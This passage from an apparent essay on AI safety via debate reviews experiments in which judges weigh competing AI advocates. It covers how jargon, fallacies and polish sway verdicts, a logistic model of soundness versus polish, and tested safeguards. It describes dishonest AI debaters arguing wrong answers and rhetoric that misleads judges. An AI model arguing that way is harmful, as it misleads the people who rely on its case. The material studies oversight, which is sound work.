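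A stronger model did not make judges more accurate here, probably because the task was different. The advocates in Khan's study could prove what the story said by quoting it. Khan and colleagues expect debate to work much worse without verified evidence, because the advocate for the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right.

Consultancy is also an easy standard to beat, since real advisers are usually right more than half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. All of them could discuss the questions with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. Hearing a second advocate protects people against a bad adviser, but may also reduce how much they benefit from a good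 one.

### Style still matters in a debate

A second advocate doesn't cancel the effect of rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, fallacies, length or an early claim meant to stick in the judge's mind. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

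Among 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own. Jargon, the closest to a pure surface feature, had an estimated effect of 7.2 points. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, so their effect was not due to length alone.

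Two features of the design probably made the effect larger. The researchers kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one of six machine judges, so ordinary jargon may have a smaller effect. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not give the kind of reply that debate is supposed to depend on, such as pointing out a fallacy or objecting to the jargon.

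Michael and colleagues found less evidence that style misled judges when they examined the roughly two dozen debates in which judges chose the wrong answer. They attributed 8% of the mistakes to rhetoric and style, and 13% to superficial features of the honest debater's behaviour. Judges more often overlooked a clear argument (38%) or followed a false intuition (29%). Some mistakes had several causes. The debaters were people who knew that a reply was coming, which may have made them less inclined to rely on rhetoric.

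### What debate could do in a moral dispute

The researchers could look up the answers to all these questions. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on ethical questions. Rahman's experiment comes closest to a moral dispute, but only because people cared about the subject.

Suppose one model argues that the state should never execute anyone and another argues that it should execute some murderers. The second can expose a false statistic about deterrence, a contradiction or an invalid step in the first model's argument. It can also raise the objection that murderers forfeit their right to life, which the first might have left out. In these respects, a moral debate resembles the debates in the experiments.

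But no quotation can settle whether murderers do forfeit that right, so the adjudicator still has to judge the disputed premise.

Researchers could add a third group to Lyu's experiment, whose members would discuss each dilemma with both versions of the model. If the two influences cancelled out, people's scores would stay close to where they began. That would show that hearing both advocates had kept people's views from depending on which version they happened to talk to, but not that their judgments had improved, since their original views might have been wrong.

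### How soundness, polish and prior views combine

A simple formula can separate what an adjudicator gains from equal polish from what they gain by seeing soundness better:

P(choose A) = logistic(a × soundness gap + b × polish gap + c × prior leaning)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), reverses the logit used in the chatbot rankings, so an input of zero gives a probability of 50%. Each gap is A's score minus B's, and prior leaning is positive if the adjudicator already favours A's conclusion. The weights a, b and c measure how strongly the gaps and prior leaning affect the choice.

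Suppose A is one unit sounder than B and the adjudicator starts out neutral. Nobody has measured the weights for moral arguments, but we can take trial values from the experiments. With equal polish, a weight of 0.3 on soundness gives about 57% correct choices, as in Carro's debates, and a weight of 2 gives 88%, as in Khan's. If judges would otherwise have split evenly, Liu's shift of 8.6 points corresponds to b × polish gap = 0.35. The table shows how often the adjudicator would choose A.

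| Polish | Poor at seeing soundness (a = 0.3) | Good at seeing soundness (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A is more polished | 66% | 91% |
| Equal | 57% | 88% |
| B is more polished | 49% | 84% |

For example, when B is more polished and the adjudicator is poor at seeing soundness, the probability of choosing the sound case is logistic(0.3 − 0.35) = logistic(−0.05), or about 49%. Giving both cases the same polish raises this to 57%. The adjudicator still chooses the unsound case 43% of the time because the weight on soundness is still 0.3. Raising that weight to 2 would help far more.

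Equalizing polish may not raise accuracy on average. If the sounder case is the more polished one half the time, the adjudicator with a = 0.3 is right in about 57% of cases, the same as with equal polish. If the sounder case is the more polished one 70% of the time, as might happen with careful human writing, the adjudicator is right 61% of the time, and equalizing polish lowers accuracy by four points. Equal polish is most useful when the weaker case tends to be better written, perhaps because one party can pay for a better model.

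A person's prior leaning can matter more than either soundness or polish. Suppose someone would choose B's conclusion 73% of the time if the two cases were equally good, so that c × prior leaning = −1. If A's case is sounder and both are equally polished, this person would choose A only 33% of the time if a, the weight on soundness, is 0.3, but 73% of the time if a is 2.

The formula assumes that polish does not affect how well people can judge soundness. If jargon or decoration hides a flaw in the reasoning, the weight on soundness will also fall. Two equally plain cases could then be easier to judge than two equally ornate ones, even though the polish gap is zero in both pairs.

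### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

The debate experiments include many safeguards, but usually in every debate. To find out whether a safeguard helps, researchers have to compare judging with and without it.

| Safeguard | Used with human judges? | Compared with and without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | Yes | No |
| One shared plain style | No | No |
| The same model writing both sides | Yes | No |
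| Swapped order | Yes | No |
| Premises stated in advance | No | Only a related rule, with a machine judge |
| Questions from the judge | Yes | Yes, with no gain in accuracy |
| First answer recorded before the debate | Yes | No |
| Reasons recorded before the verdict | No | No |

Equal length is easy to enforce. Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per turn, and Carro and colleagues used 100. One side may still fit in more claims within the same limit, and a limit can hurt a sound case that takes longer to explain. In the earlier experiment with championship debaters, an AI lost its lead when held to human length and speed. That result makes a limit seem sensible, but it doesn't show that limits lead to better verdicts.

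A shared plain style would also remove differences in vocabulary and layout. A third model could rewrite both cases in short sentences without headings or bold text. Models often change the content when they rewrite, so someone would have to check each version against the original list of premises. The advocates could do this by objecting to any rewrite that weakened their case.

Having the same model write both sides makes the advocates about equally skilled in general, though not necessarily on a given question. In Michael's experiment, judges who heard only GPT-4 were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one, apparently because it was bad at lying. That imbalance helped the judges, but in a moral dispute it could hurt them if the model has learned to argue one side more readily than the other. Two copies of a model may also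 overlook the same arguments, so an adjudicator still needs objections from people who hold each view.

Swapping the order of the advocates' cases cancels out any advantage of going first across a group of judges, but not for a single reader. Carro and colleagues prepared every debate in both orders and showed each judge only one. A panel can do the same by giving half its members each version. Someone deciding alone can reread the cases in reverse order, but may already have made up their mind. It also helps if the advocates write each round at the same time, as Carro's did, so that neither can always reply to the other.

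#### Stating premises and asking questions

These safeguards are more promising in principle because they might lead the adjudicator to give more weight to soundness. If each advocate lists its premises before arguing, the adjudicator can check whether the conclusion follows and see which premise the other side rejects. An advocate also can't change its position unnoticed. In the death-penalty example, it would have to say at the start whether the right to life has exceptions.

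Irving and colleagues tested a related rule on handwritten digits. Two programs revealed six pixels of a digit to a machine judge, which had to identify the digit. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 74.4% of the time when the programs chose them in a debate. When the dishonest program had to commit to one false answer in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. Commitment made lying harder in this test, but both sides accepted the pixels as facts, and the two sides of a moral argument often don't agree on the premises.

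Khan's judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study and found that people who had more than one exchange with a model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. This doesn't show that questioning did harm, because harder factual questions may have led to longer conversations. Questioning could be more useful in a moral dispute, where a judge can test a premise directly with a well-chosen counterexample, but nobody has compared moral verdicts with and without questioning.

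#### Recording a judgment before the verdict

Carro's and Rahman's judges recorded an answer before the debate so the researchers could measure how it changed. Rahman's judges also explained their final answer in writing. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped these steps, so their effect on accuracy is unknown. Writing down a first answer could even make people defend it.

It might be safer for the adjudicator to record reasons first instead of an answer. After reading both cases, they would write down which premises they accept, which objections remain unanswered and what would change their mind, and only then choose a side. Someone else could check whether the verdict follows from the notes. However, like the federal judges' written reasons, the notes might leave out something that influenced the verdict.

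Michael and colleagues found that the judge had stopped after one round in 25% of the wrong verdicts, and immediately after switching sides in 8%. They therefore also suggest requiring one more round in both situations, to give the other advocate a chance to answer the point that had just won the judge over.

#### Using several adjudicators

Carro and colleagues also combined the independent verdicts of several judges. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

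Majority voting helps when panel members are right more often than not and make different mistakes. In the formula above, three independent and neutral adjudicators with equal polish and a = 0.3 would reach the right majority verdict 61% of the time, compared with 57% for one alone. But if all three lean against A as strongly as the person in the earlier example, the majority would choose A only 26% of the time, compared with 33% for one alone. A panel on a moral question therefore needs members who initially disagree, and even then voting would not correct a preference for polished prose that they all share.
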